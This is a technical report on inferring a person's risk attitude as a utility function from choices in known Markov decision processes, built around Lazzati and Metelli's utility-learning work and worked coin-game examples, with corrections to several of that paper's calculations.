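# Inferring a person's risk-sensitive utility function from choices in known Markov decision processes

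## The problem and the concepts it needs

Utility learning is the problem of inferring a person's attitude to risk from a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. An observer watches someone act in an environment with known payoffs, then looks for a utility function under which the observed choices were the best ones available. This function is a curve that gives the value of each total payoff to that person. The problem belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour. Utility learning drops the assumption, made in most IRL work, that people maximise their average gain.

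A person plays three rounds of a game. In each round they can take €40 for certain or flip a fair coin that pays €100 on heads and nothing on tails. They flip in the first two rounds, get tails both times, and take the €40 in the third. A flip pays €50 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would have flipped again. This person gave up €10 of average gain for certainty, but only in the last round, when they had won nothing so far. An observer would like to know how large the prize for heads would have to be for the person to flip a third time, and whether they would still have taken the €40 after two heads.

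### The decision process and its returns

The standard way to write down such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). With a fixed number of steps, an MDP has six parts:

- a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$
- the number of steps $H$ and the starting state $s_0$
- the transition probabilities $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$
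- the reward $r_h(s,a)$, a number between 0 and 1

The transitions are random but the rewards are not, so the coin game's three rounds take four steps. At each of the first three steps, the person chooses and moves to a state called "heads", "tails" or "sure". The payoff for that state arrives at the next step, so the fourth step only collects the payoff from the third round. In units of €100, the rewards for the three states are 1, 0 and 0.4, respectively.

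The return $G$ is the sum of the rewards over one run, so it lies between 0 and $H$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and step, while a non-Markovian policy also uses the history. Each policy produces a return distribution, which gives the probability of each possible return. Here are two policies for the coin game.

| Return | Flip in every round | Flip, but take the €40 in the last round if nothing is won yet |
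|---|---|---|
| €0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| €40 | 0 | 1/4 |
| €100 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| €200 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| €300 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Average | €150 | €147.50 |

The person's three choices match the policy in the right-hand column. That policy costs €2.50 on average and removes the one-in-eight chance of going home with nothing. It is non-Markovian because the state "tails" doesn't record earlier wins. A person needs the whole column to judge a policy unless they care only about the average, which is in the bottom row of the table.

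### Expected utility and the shape of the curve

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the classical way of ranking such columns in 1944. Call any list of outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this formula from conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity). If one lottery ranks between two others, the person is indifferent between it and some mixture of those two (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the person prefers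 (independence). Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some function $u$. Those preferences determine $u$ except for its scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to sequential choice by treating each policy as a lottery over returns $G$. The value of a policy $\pi$ to the person is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(G)]$, where $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing. Setting $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$ fixes the scale and starting point of $U$, so that two different curves always represent different preferences.

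The shape of $U$ determines the person's attitude to risk. If $U$ is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral, because expected utility then ranks policies in the same order as the average return. If $U$ is concave, each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, and the person is risk-averse, turning down some gambles that are favourable on average. If $U$ is convex, each extra euro adds more, and the person is risk-seeking. Kimball, an economist, traces the connection between concavity and risk aversion to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. $U$ can also be concave over some returns and convex over others. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, recalls that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a curve in 1948 to explain why the same people gamble in casinos and insure their houses.

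The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person values as much as a particular gamble, summarizes the curve's effect on that gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average minus its certainty equivalent. In the coin game, let $U(G)=2\sqrt{G}$, which satisfies $U(0)=0$ and $U(4)=4$. For a person with nothing in hand, one flip has expected utility $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$. A sure return of 0.25, or €25, also has utility 1, so €25 is the certainty equivalent. The flip's average is €50, so the risk premium is €25. The person takes the €40 because it exceeds the certainty equivalent. Under the convex curve $U(G)=G^2/4$, the flip's certainty equivalent would be about €71, well above its average.

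With the square-root curve, the answer changes once the person has won something:

| Won so far | Certainty equivalent of one more flip | Risk premium | Last-round choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €25.00 | €25.00 | take the €40 |
| €100 | €45.71 | €4.29 | flip |
| €200 | €47.47 | €2.53 | flip |

Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964) named this pattern decreasing risk aversion and related it to a local measure of how strongly the curve bends, $-u''(w)/u'(w)$ at wealth $w$. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) states that if this measure falls as wealth rises, so does the premium a person will pay to be rid of a given risk. Pratt thought many people would want their choices to have this property, since the rich have less need of insurance against a fixed loss. For $2\sqrt{G}$ the measure is $1/(2G)$, which falls as $G$ rises. In the coin game,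 the policy with the highest expected utility under this curve is to flip twice and take the €40 only if both flips came up tails. Its certainty equivalent is about €133, against €126 for flipping every time.

So the square root fits the three observed choices, but many other curves fit them too. To narrow them down, an interviewer could use the method Stefánsson describes and ask what chance of winning €100 would make the person indifferent between that gamble and a sure €40. Someone with the square-root curve would answer about 63 per cent, which puts the utility of €40 at 63 per cent of the utility of €100. Observed choices yield only inequalities. For example, a person who takes the €40 over a 50 per cent chance of €100 shows only that $U(0.4)\ge \tfrac12 U(1)$.

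### What goes wrong under risk neutrality

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the classical problem of extracting the reward function behind optimal behaviour in an MDP. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics, give two reasons why Ng and Russell wanted to do this. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and a reward function inferred from an expert could be used to train a machine to do the expert's job. Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. They therefore added rules of thumb that favour rewards under which the observed policy clearly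 does better than other policies.

"Optimal" in that formulation means achieving the highest expected sum of rewards, discounted over time. This assumes that the demonstrator, the person whose choices the observer records, is risk-neutral. If the real demonstrator is risk-averse, the observer can account for that caution only through the inferred reward.

In the coin game, suppose the observer does not know how much the person values each payoff, assumes risk neutrality, and sees the person take the €40 in the last round. If the reward for getting nothing is set at zero, the observer must conclude that €100 is worth at most twice as much as €40. Suppose the same person is then offered a choice between one certain payment of €100 and two certain payments of €40. According to the inferred rewards, the two smaller payments are at least as good, but anyone who prefers more money to less would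 take the €100. Under risk neutrality, the person's first two flips also imply that €100 is worth at least twice as much as €40. To fit all the choices, the observer can either settle on exactly twice and treat the person as indifferent every time, or let the value of money change from one round to the next. Neither is a believable account of someone who took the €40 to avoid leaving with nothing.

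A separate utility function removes this difficulty. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the transitions are deterministic, every strictly increasing $U$ leads to the same optimal policies as the plain return, so attitudes to risk affect choices only where there is risk. Keeping the reward and the utility function separate also matters for prediction. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which explain behaviour equally well in one environment can imply different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. A reward that includes someone's caution about one coin is a poor guide to their choices with another.

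In dynamic discrete choice, the field in which economists estimate preferences from sequential choices, "utility" often means the payoff of a single period, and these payoffs are summed over time. In utility learning, the single-period payoff is called the reward, and $U$ applies once, to the total reward.

### Three learning problems, and what the observer knows

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ is optimal for some reward $r^E$ and some utility $U^E$:

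$$\pi^E \in \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\,U^E\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^E_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big].$$

An observer might know the reward and want the utility, know the utility and want the reward, or know neither and want both. Classical IRL infers the reward and assumes the utility is linear. Learning both at once needs the fewest assumptions and is the hardest. This report is mainly about learning the utility from a known reward, and "utility learning" refers only to that problem. Lazzati and Metelli chose it partly as a step towards learning both. They also had a precedent in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, where the observer knows a demonstrator's goal and infers which constraints the demonstrator respects.

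In a "known" Markov decision process, the observer knows the states, the actions, the number of steps, the starting state and every reward. Knowing the rewards is a reasonable assumption when they are money or points in a game, but much less so when they are comfort or safety. In the theoretical analysis, the observer also knows the transition probabilities exactly. For the algorithms, the observer only needs to be able to sample them, by picking any state, action and step and drawing a next state as often as needed. The observer sees the demonstrator's behaviour either as a complete policy or as a finite set of recorded runs. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead treats the reward as unknown and infers it from the dynamics and the behaviour.

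A less visible assumption is that the demonstrator also knows the probabilities, or at least acts on the right ones. Someone who believes the coin favours tails will take the €40 without being risk-averse. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players in which the reward is set at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and the researchers infer what servers believe about the effect of serving in each direction. With the reward fixed, odd choices can be evidence about either beliefs or attitudes to risk. Utility learning holds the beliefs fixed in order to infer the attitudes to risk.

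This way of learning utilities predates its application to MDPs. In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) worked with decision trees, which branch at choices and chance events and have no rewards along the way. Working back from the ends of the tree, they turned the observed decisions into linear constraints on the unknown utilities, similar to the inequality $U(0.4)\ge\tfrac12 U(1)$. Many utility functions usually satisfy all the constraints, so they began with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that expresses what seemed plausible beforehand. They then used random sampling to approximate this distribution restricted to the functions that satisfy the constraints. Lazzati and Metelli posed the problem for MDPs in 2024 and published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following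 year. In an MDP, rewards accumulate along the way, and the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

They name three uses for an inferred utility, and each requires a different standard of accuracy. Predicting what the person will do in a new environment requires the inferred utility to give the same optimal policies there as the true one. Imitating the person requires a policy chosen with the inferred utility to be nearly optimal under the true one, though in the same environment one could copy the person's actions without estimating $U$. Assessing plans on the person's behalf requires the two utilities to assign similar values to every policy, including policies the person would never choose.

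That last use depends on what the curve means. Critics of expected utility, whose case Stefánsson reviews, object that a concave $U$ conflates a dislike of risk with the fact that money matters less to people who have more of it. They imagine two people who both insist that every pound is worth the same to them. One enjoys gambling and accepts an even bet to win or lose £100, while the other detests gambling and refuses it. Many economists have answered that $U$ need only represent choices, whatever goes on in people's minds. That answer seems good enough for prediction. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to recommend a plan because the person would value it, since the recommendation then relies on $U$ as a measure of value and not just as a record of past choices.

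## Why risk-sensitive choices depend on what has already been earned

In Lazzati and Metelli's model of behaviour, a planning method turns the reward and the utility function $U$ into choices. The observer has to assume what this method is because, as they point out, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone does not determine both what someone wants and how they plan. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator follows whichever policy has the highest expected utility of the total return. Because $U$ applies to the total, the value of the next €50 depends on how much the demonstrator has already earned.

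### One state, two choices

Lazzati and Metelli motivated the first version of their paper with a small example. A person arrives in a state having earned either nothing or €100. They can then take €50 for certain, or a gamble that pays €200 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. A risk-averse person, they suggest, might take the €50 with empty pockets and gamble with €100 in hand. The curve $U(x)=\ln(1+x)$, with $x$ in euros, produces exactly this pattern. (Rescaling the curve so that $U(H)=H$ would change no choice.)

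| Earned so far | Expected utility of the sure €50 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | $\ln 51 = 3.93$ | $\tfrac12\ln 1+\tfrac12\ln 201 = 2.65$ | take the €50 |
| €100 | $\ln 151 = 5.02$ | $\tfrac12\ln 101+\tfrac12\ln 301 = 5.16$ | gamble |

With nothing earned, losing the gamble leaves the person at zero, at the bottom of the steepest part of the utility curve. With €100 earned, the worst outcome is still €100. The curve bends much less between €100 and €300, so the person takes the gamble for its higher average gain (€100 against €50). The person switches from the sure €50 to the gamble at earnings of exactly €24, where $(51+y)^2=(1+y)(201+y)$.

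A Markovian policy cannot switch actions based on past earnings, because the state and the step are the same in both cases. Suppose the two histories are equally likely. Always taking the €50 is then worth as much to this person as a guaranteed total of €86.76, and always gambling is worth €48.72. Choosing based on past earnings is worth €93.30, so a rule that ignores them costs this person at least €6.54. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected utility of a random mixture lies between those of the two fixed rules.

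This depends on applying $U$ once, to the total. If the person valued each payment separately and added up the results, the earlier €100 would contribute the same $\ln 101$ whatever they did next, so they would take the €50 in both cases.

### Backward induction with a running total

Backward induction, the usual way to solve an MDP, finds the value of each state at the last step, uses those values to find the best action one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start. This requires each state to have a single value at each step. In the example above, the state has two values, one for each level of past earnings.

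The remedy is to put the earnings into the state. Bäuerle and Rieder, who worked out the method in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014), trace the idea to work by David Kreps in 1977. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, use it for reinforcement learning and call the result the enlarged state space. Each enlarged state is a pair $(s,y)$, where $s$ is the original state and $y$ is the reward collected so far. After action $a$, the next original state follows the usual probabilities $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$, and the running total becomes $y+r_h(s,a)$. The enlarged process pays nothing until the end, when it pays the utility of the final total. It is an ordinary MDP, and backward induction on it takes two lines:

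$$V_{H+1}(s,y)=U(y),$$

$$V_h(s,y)=\max_a \sum_{s'} p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}\big(s',\,y+r_h(s,a)\big).$$

In state $s$ with total $y$ at step $h$, the best action is the one that attains the maximum. To follow this policy in the original process, the person only has to keep track of how much they have earned.

The full calculation below uses the coin game with the square-root utility function $U(G)=2\sqrt{G}$. Each round's payoff arrives one step late, so "won so far" includes the payoff the current state is about to deliver.

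| Round | Won so far | Flip | Take the €40 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €0 | 1.000 | 1.265 | take the €40 |
| 3 | €40 | 1.816 | 1.789 | flip |
| 3 | €80 | 2.236 | 2.191 | flip |
| 3 | €100 | 2.414 | 2.366 | flip |
| 3 | €140 | 2.732 | 2.683 | flip |
| 3 | €200 | 3.146 | 3.098 | flip |
| 2 | €0 | 1.840 | 1.816 | flip |
| 2 | €40 | 2.274 | 2.236 | flip |
| 2 | €100 | 2.780 | 2.732 | flip |
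| 1 | €0 | 2.310 | 2.274 | flip |

The round 3 entries use the utility curve directly. With €100 won, a flip leads to €200 or €100, so its value is $\tfrac12 U(2)+\tfrac12 U(1)=2.414$. The round 2 entries use the better choice from each row of round 3. With nothing won, a flip leads to €100 (worth 2.414) or to nothing (worth 1.265, because the person will then take the €40), for an average of 1.840. Taking the €40 leads to the round 3 row for €40, worth 1.816. The last row gives the value of the whole game, 2.310.

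The table also shows that the choice depends on the round as well as the running total. With nothing won, the person flips in round 2 but takes the sure money in round 3. After losing in round 2 they can still take the €40, but after losing in round 3 they have no choices left.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that a person who knows the current state, the step and the total so far cannot do better by also remembering more, such as the order of wins and losses. Two histories that match in all three have the same possible futures, and each future leads to the same final return, so the same choices are best after both. They present the theory in terms of costs to minimise and note that rewards work in the same way. Wu and Xu prove the result for random rewards and any continuous and strictly increasing $U$.

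Tracking the reward earned so far makes the state space larger. In the coin game, the nine possible results of the first two rounds give only six different totals, but longer processes can have so many totals that practical algorithms round rewards to a grid.

Past earnings also matter under some theories other than expected utility. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the current state and the running total are also enough to choose optimally for a person with a goal such as maximizing the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. Choices that vary with past winnings are therefore good evidence against risk neutrality, but not yet evidence for a utility function.

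### When past earnings make no difference

In an environment with deterministic transitions, past earnings don't affect which choice is best, whatever the shape of $U$. Each fixed rule for choosing actions leads to one known return, and a strictly increasing $U$ ranks those returns from smallest to largest. The best plan is therefore the path with the highest return, and a person can follow it by knowing only which step they are on. If the players of the coin game could see all the results in advance, cautious and reckless players would make the same choices. Lazzati and Metelli's result about deterministic transitions rests on this argument, which implies that we can't learn anything about a person's attitude to risk by watching them in such an environment.

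A different exception arises from one particular family of curves, the exponential utilities

$$U(y)=\frac{1-e^{-\beta y}}{\beta}.$$

Wu and Xu note that these curves are risk-averse when $\beta$ is positive. Yet past earnings have no effect on the choices they imply, because for any past total $y$ and future reward $g$,

$$U(y+g)=U(y)+e^{-\beta y}\,U(g).$$

The past adds the same constant to every option and multiplies every option's expected utility by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. Pratt's measure of how strongly the curve bends equals $\beta$ everywhere. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the running total then drops out of backward induction. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the simplified calculation in terms of certainty equivalents. With the sign of $\beta$ chosen as above, it is

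$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_h(s,a)-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta V_{h+1}(s')}\Big\}.$$

Here $V_h(s)$ is the certainty equivalent of everything still to come. No term for past reward appears.

In the earlier choice between €50 and an even chance of €200, a person with $\beta=0.02$ per euro has a certainty equivalent of €33.75 for the gamble, whether they have earned nothing or €100, so they take the €50 both times. With $\beta=0.01$ the certainty equivalent is €56.62 and they gamble both times, as a risk-neutral person would. So a Markovian policy does not show that someone is risk-neutral. The observer can rule out risk neutrality from the choices made with $\beta=0.02$, since the person twice turns down a gamble worth €100 on average, but not from those made with $\beta=0.01$.

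A choice that changes with past earnings is stronger evidence than one that stays the same. Linear and exponential utility functions are the only ones for which past earnings don't matter in any environment. A person who takes the €50 when they have earned nothing, but gambles after earning €100, therefore can't have a linear utility function. They can have an exponential one only if $\beta$ is about 0.0122, where the two options are equally good and either choice is optimal whatever the person has earned.

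Whether a policy counts as Markovian also depends on what the observer includes in the state. Bäuerle and Rieder study a gambler who stakes part of their capital in each of several identical games, winning the amount staked with probability $p$ and losing it otherwise. If the gambler's utility is a power of their final capital, the best fraction to stake is the same in every game and at every level of capital. With a square-root utility and $p=0.6$, the fraction is 5/13, or about 38 per cent, so the gambler stakes about €38 when they have €100 and about €77 when they have €200. Earlier wins affect the stake, but the policy is Markovian because the state is the gambler's capital, which already includes those wins.

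### How much a person loses by ignoring the past

Lazzati and Metelli use a four-step example to show that the best Markovian policy can fall well short of the best policy overall. The person first receives 1 or 0 with equal probability. They then reach a state where they can take a sure 0.5 or gamble on getting 1 rather than 0. Their utility rises steeply up to a return of 0.5, stays almost flat until 1.5, and rises steeply again towards 2. Someone like this very much wants to avoid leaving with nothing, very much wants the top prize, and cares little about anything in between. In terms of a constant $x$, the values are

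$$U(0.5)=x-0.1,\quad U(1)=x,\quad U(1.5)=x+0.1,\quad U(2)=3.99,$$

and the gamble succeeds with probability $x/3.99$. With these numbers, every Markovian policy has the same expected utility, $x$. The best policy gambles after receiving 1 and takes the sure 0.5 after receiving 0.

Lazzati and Metelli state that the difference is 0.5, but their example doesn't give that figure. They define $x$ as the solution of

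$$x-\frac{x^2}{3.99}-0.1=1,$$

which has no real solution, because the left-hand side never exceeds 0.8975. The conference version of the proof contains this equation, and the official record of Lazzati and Metelli's paper shows no correction. With $x=2$, which makes the loss almost as large as it can be, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy at the choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always gamble, never gamble, or choose at random | 2.000 |
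| Gamble only after receiving 1 | 2.449 |

The loss is about 0.449, or about 0.403 with the paper's approximate value of 2.6 for $x$. Changing the utility function and the odds of the gamble can bring the loss in this environment arbitrarily close to 0.5, but not to 0.5 itself. Adding one step, which raises the top of the utility scale from 4 to 5, makes a loss of exactly 0.5 possible. For example, if the gamble has even odds and $U(0.5)=2.1$, $U(1)=2.2$, $U(1.5)=2.3$ and $U(2)=4.4$, the best policy scores 2.7 and every Markovian policy scores 2.2.

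So the qualitative claim holds, and ignoring past earnings causes a large loss. In the four-step example with $x=2$, the best Markovian policy is worth exactly a sure return of 1, while the policy that uses past earnings is worth more than a sure return of 1.5.

A Markovian policy may at least depend on the step. In another of their examples, Lazzati and Metelli take away that information too. The person makes the same choice twice: a sure 0.5, or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. The utilities of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.15, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The big jump comes between 1 and 1.5, so the person needs one sure payment and one successful gamble. The published calculation contains an arithmetic slip, which leads to scores of 0.3 for the best policy that depends on the step and 0.21 for the best one that does not. The correct figures are these:

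| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the sure payment both times | 0.200 |
| Gamble both times | 0.311 |
| Gamble with probability 9/16 each time | 0.481 |
| Take the sure payment once and gamble once | 0.700 |

Their conclusion still holds, and the gap is wider than they reported. A person who can't tell the first choice from the second does best by choosing at random, but does much better if they can tell them apart. Tracking past earnings as well doesn't help here, because no policy can achieve more than 0.7. Someone who follows the best policy gambles in exactly half of their choices, so their consistent behaviour looks random to an observer who records only the state.

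### Why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning still falls short

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if the states don't record past earnings, no new reward function can capture a person's caution under the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, power and quadratic). For example, suppose a task has two steps that each pay 0 or 1, and the new rewards in each run must add up to the utility of the original return. The run that pays twice and the run that pays nothing together contain the same four single-step rewards as the two runs that pay once. The utility must therefore satisfy $U(2)+U(0)=2U(1)$, which is false for any strictly concave $U$.

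This applies even to exponential utility, for which a Markovian policy is optimal. The observer can always find some reward that makes a given Markovian policy optimal in one environment, but that reward won't rank all the other policies as the person does.

The other idea is to add past reward to the state and run ordinary IRL on the enlarged process. The demonstrator's policy is Markovian there, so the standard methods apply. Lazzati and Metelli give several reasons why this only partly solves the problem. One is that the reward is unknown in ordinary IRL, so the observer can't compute the running total. The observer would have to put the entire sequence of past states and actions into the state, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length.

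When the reward is known, the running total can be calculated, but including it in the state can make the state space exponentially large. Many IRL methods also assume that people choose an action with a probability that depends on its value in the current state. Researchers proposed these probability formulas for the original states, and it isn't clear that they describe people equally well when each state includes the running total.

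Lazzati and Metelli also object that a reward inferred with the new state representation can't be carried over to other environments. In the coin game, ordinary IRL may assign a separate reward to each of the 31 enlarged states, or even to each action in each state. It doesn't require those rewards to be zero before the end, or to depend only on the final total. The utility function has just nine unknown values, one for each possible return other than zero, and they keep their meaning in any other game with the same returns. An observer could impose the missing restrictions on the enlarged process, but that would be utility learning.

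## What behaviour in one environment reveals about the utility

Knowing what a coin-game player would do in every situation narrows down the nine unknown values of $U$ but does not determine them. Any utility function under which the observed policy is optimal remains possible, and Lazzati and Metelli call the set of these functions the feasible set.

### From choices to inequalities

Write $\eta^{\pi}(y)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to return $y$. A utility function $U$ is in the feasible set of the demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ exactly when

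$$\sum_y \big(\eta^{\pi^E}(y)-\eta^{\pi}(y)\big)\,U(y)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Each alternative policy gives one inequality that is linear in the unknown utility values, so if two utility curves fit the behaviour, any average of them does too.

Lazzati and Metelli also prove an equivalent condition on individual choices. A situation here means a state, a step and a running total together. A utility function is feasible if and only if the demonstrator's action is at least as good as any other in every situation they reach with positive probability, regardless of what they would do in other situations.

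Take a coin-game player who always flips, except that they take the €40 in the last round if they have won nothing. Comparing each of their choices with every alternative plan gives a long list of inequalities, but most of them follow from these six:

| Situation | Choice | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Round 3, €0 won | take the €40 | $U(0.4)\ge\tfrac12U(1)$ |
| Round 3, €100 won | flip | $\tfrac12U(1)+\tfrac12U(2)\ge U(1.4)$ |
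| Round 3, €200 won | flip | $\tfrac12U(2)+\tfrac12U(3)\ge U(2.4)$ |
| Round 2, €0 won | flip | $\tfrac12U(0.4)+\tfrac14U(1)+\tfrac14U(2)\ge U(0.8)$ |
| Round 2, €100 won | flip | $\tfrac14U(1)+\tfrac12U(2)+\tfrac14U(3)\ge U(1.8)$ |
| Round 1 | flip | $\tfrac14U(0.4)+\tfrac14U(1)+\tfrac38U(2)+\tfrac18U(3)\ge U(1.2)$ |

The inequality from taking the €40 rules out the straight line and every convex curve, because for those $U(0.4)$ is at most $0.4\,U(1)$. The square-root curve satisfies all six inequalities.

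Curves that imply very different behaviour elsewhere also fit the player's choices in this game. For example, the observer wanted to know how large the prize for heads would have to be for the player to flip a third time after two tails. The answer is €160 with the square-root curve, but €100 with other feasible curves and above €300 with some. One such curve rises to 0.99 at €40 and then only to 1.02 at €300. A player with that curve wants to avoid leaving with nothing and hardly cares about winning more than €40.

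### One choice worked through

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the feasible set with a smaller environment of two steps. One action pays €100 at once and the other pays €50. Chance then adds a further payment, which gives these returns:

| Return | Action that pays €100 first | Action that pays €50 first |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| €150 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| €200 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | €135 | €140 |

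The demonstrator takes the €100. Since $H=2$, the scale fixes $U(2)=2$, and the choice implies

$$0.4\,U(1)+0.5\,U(1.5)+0.2\;\ge\;0.2\,U(1)+0.8\,U(1.5),$$

which simplifies to

$$U(1.5)\;\le\;\tfrac23+\tfrac23\,U(1).$$

Both columns of the table include a 0.2 chance of €100 and a 0.5 chance of €150. Without this shared part, the demonstrator in effect preferred a gamble averaging about €133 (a one-in-three chance of €200, otherwise €100) to a sure €150.

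A risk-neutral person would not do this, because the linear utility has $U(1)=1$ and $U(1.5)=1.5$, but the inequality allows $U(1.5)$ to be at most 1.33. No concave utility satisfies the inequality either. Concavity requires $U(1.5)$ to be at least halfway between $U(1)$ and $U(2)$, or $1+\tfrac12U(1)$, which exceeds $\tfrac23+\tfrac23U(1)$ whenever $U(1)$ is below 2, as it must be. This single choice therefore rules out risk neutrality and risk aversion over the whole range.

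Many utility functions are still consistent with the choice. Before the choice, $U(1)$ and $U(1.5)$ could be any two numbers between 0 and 2 with $U(1) < U(1.5)$. These pairs fill a triangle on a plot of $U(1.5)$ against $U(1)$, and the choice rules out exactly two thirds of its area.

The behaviour also doesn't imply that the demonstrator is risk-seeking in general. Lazzati and Metelli draw a convex curve as their example from the set, but the set also contains the curve with $U(1)=1.5$ and $U(1.5)=1.6$, joined by straight lines. Someone with this curve would give up an even chance of €200 or nothing for any sure amount above €67. Many convex curves, meanwhile, don't fit the behaviour. Among the power curves $2(G/2)^k$, only those with $k$ above about 3.08 fit, so a person with the moderately risk-seeking curve $G^2/2$ would have taken the €50 first.

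No policy in this environment gives a return of €50, so the only constraint on $U(0.5)$ is that the curve is increasing. $U(0.5)$ can therefore be anywhere between 0 and $U(1)$. The utility of every other return that no policy can reach is also constrained only by the curve being increasing.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred utility is used. It can matter for prediction. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which two feasible utilities lead to opposite choices once the transition probabilities change.

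The demonstrator first chooses between two gambles. The wide gamble pays €0, €25, €75 or €100, each with probability 1/4. The narrow gamble pays €25 or €75 with equal probability. Both average €50. The demonstrator takes the wide gamble, which implies

$$U(0.25)+U(0.75)\le U(1).$$

Here are two utilities that satisfy this inequality:

| | $U(0.25)$ | $U(0.75)$ | $U(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
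| $U_2$ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Now a long shot replaces the narrow gamble. It pays €100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The wide gamble stays as it was.

| Expected utility | Wide gamble | Long shot | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $U_1$ | 0.505 | 0.597 | long shot |
| Under $U_2$ | 0.7475 | 0.597 | wide gamble |

The utilities differ only in the value of €75. The first choice gave an upper bound on $U(0.25)+U(0.75)$ but no lower bound, and the new choice depends on how far below the upper bound the sum lies. Both environments have the same four possible returns, so the failure doesn't come from extending the curve to amounts the observer never saw.

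Changing the rewards can also make two utilities that fit the same behaviour predict different choices. In another of their examples, the demonstrator prefers an even chance of €100 or nothing to a gamble that pays €50 with probability 0.9 and €150 with probability 0.1. This requires $U(1.5)\le 5U(1)-9U(0.5)$, with amounts in hundreds of euros. (The published proof reverses the inequality, but its two utilities satisfy the correct version.) Both utilities assign 0.1 to €50 and 1.5 to €150, but one assigns 0.9 to €100 and the other 0.8. After the rewards change, the demonstrator's old action leads to €50 or €150 with equal probability, which is worth 0.8 under either utility. The alternative leads to €100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. It is worth 0.81 under the first utility and 0.72 under the second, so the demonstrator should switch actions under the first but not the second.

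### Imitating the person and valuing plans

Imitation can fail even when the environment stays the same. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, the demonstrator takes a sure €50 when they could have had a 9 per cent chance of €100, or nothing at all. One feasible utility has $U(0.5)=0.1$ and $U(1)=0.1/0.09\approx1.11$, which makes the sure €50 and the 9 per cent chance equal in value. Another has $U(0.5)=1.099$ and $U(1)=1.1$. An imitator who plans with the first utility may therefore take the 9 per cent chance. If the second is the true utility, the imitator scores 0.099 where the demonstrator scored 1.099, a loss of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

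The imitator could still choose the 9 per cent chance without an exact tie. If $U(1)$ is slightly lower, the sure €50 becomes the only optimal action, but the 9 per cent chance is still nearly as good under that utility, and planning algorithms usually find only nearly optimal policies.

For assessing plans on the person's behalf, Lazzati and Metelli measure the disagreement between two utilities by the largest difference in expected utility over all policies:

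$$d^{\text{all}}(U_1,U_2)=\max_{\pi}\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_1(G)]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_2(G)]\big|.$$

This distance is at most the largest gap between the two curves at a reachable return, because the difference for any one policy is an average of such gaps. It can be much smaller, as with the two utilities from the wide and narrow gambles. They differ by 0.97 at €75, but no policy in the original environment reaches €75 with probability above 1/2, so the distance between them in that environment is 0.485.

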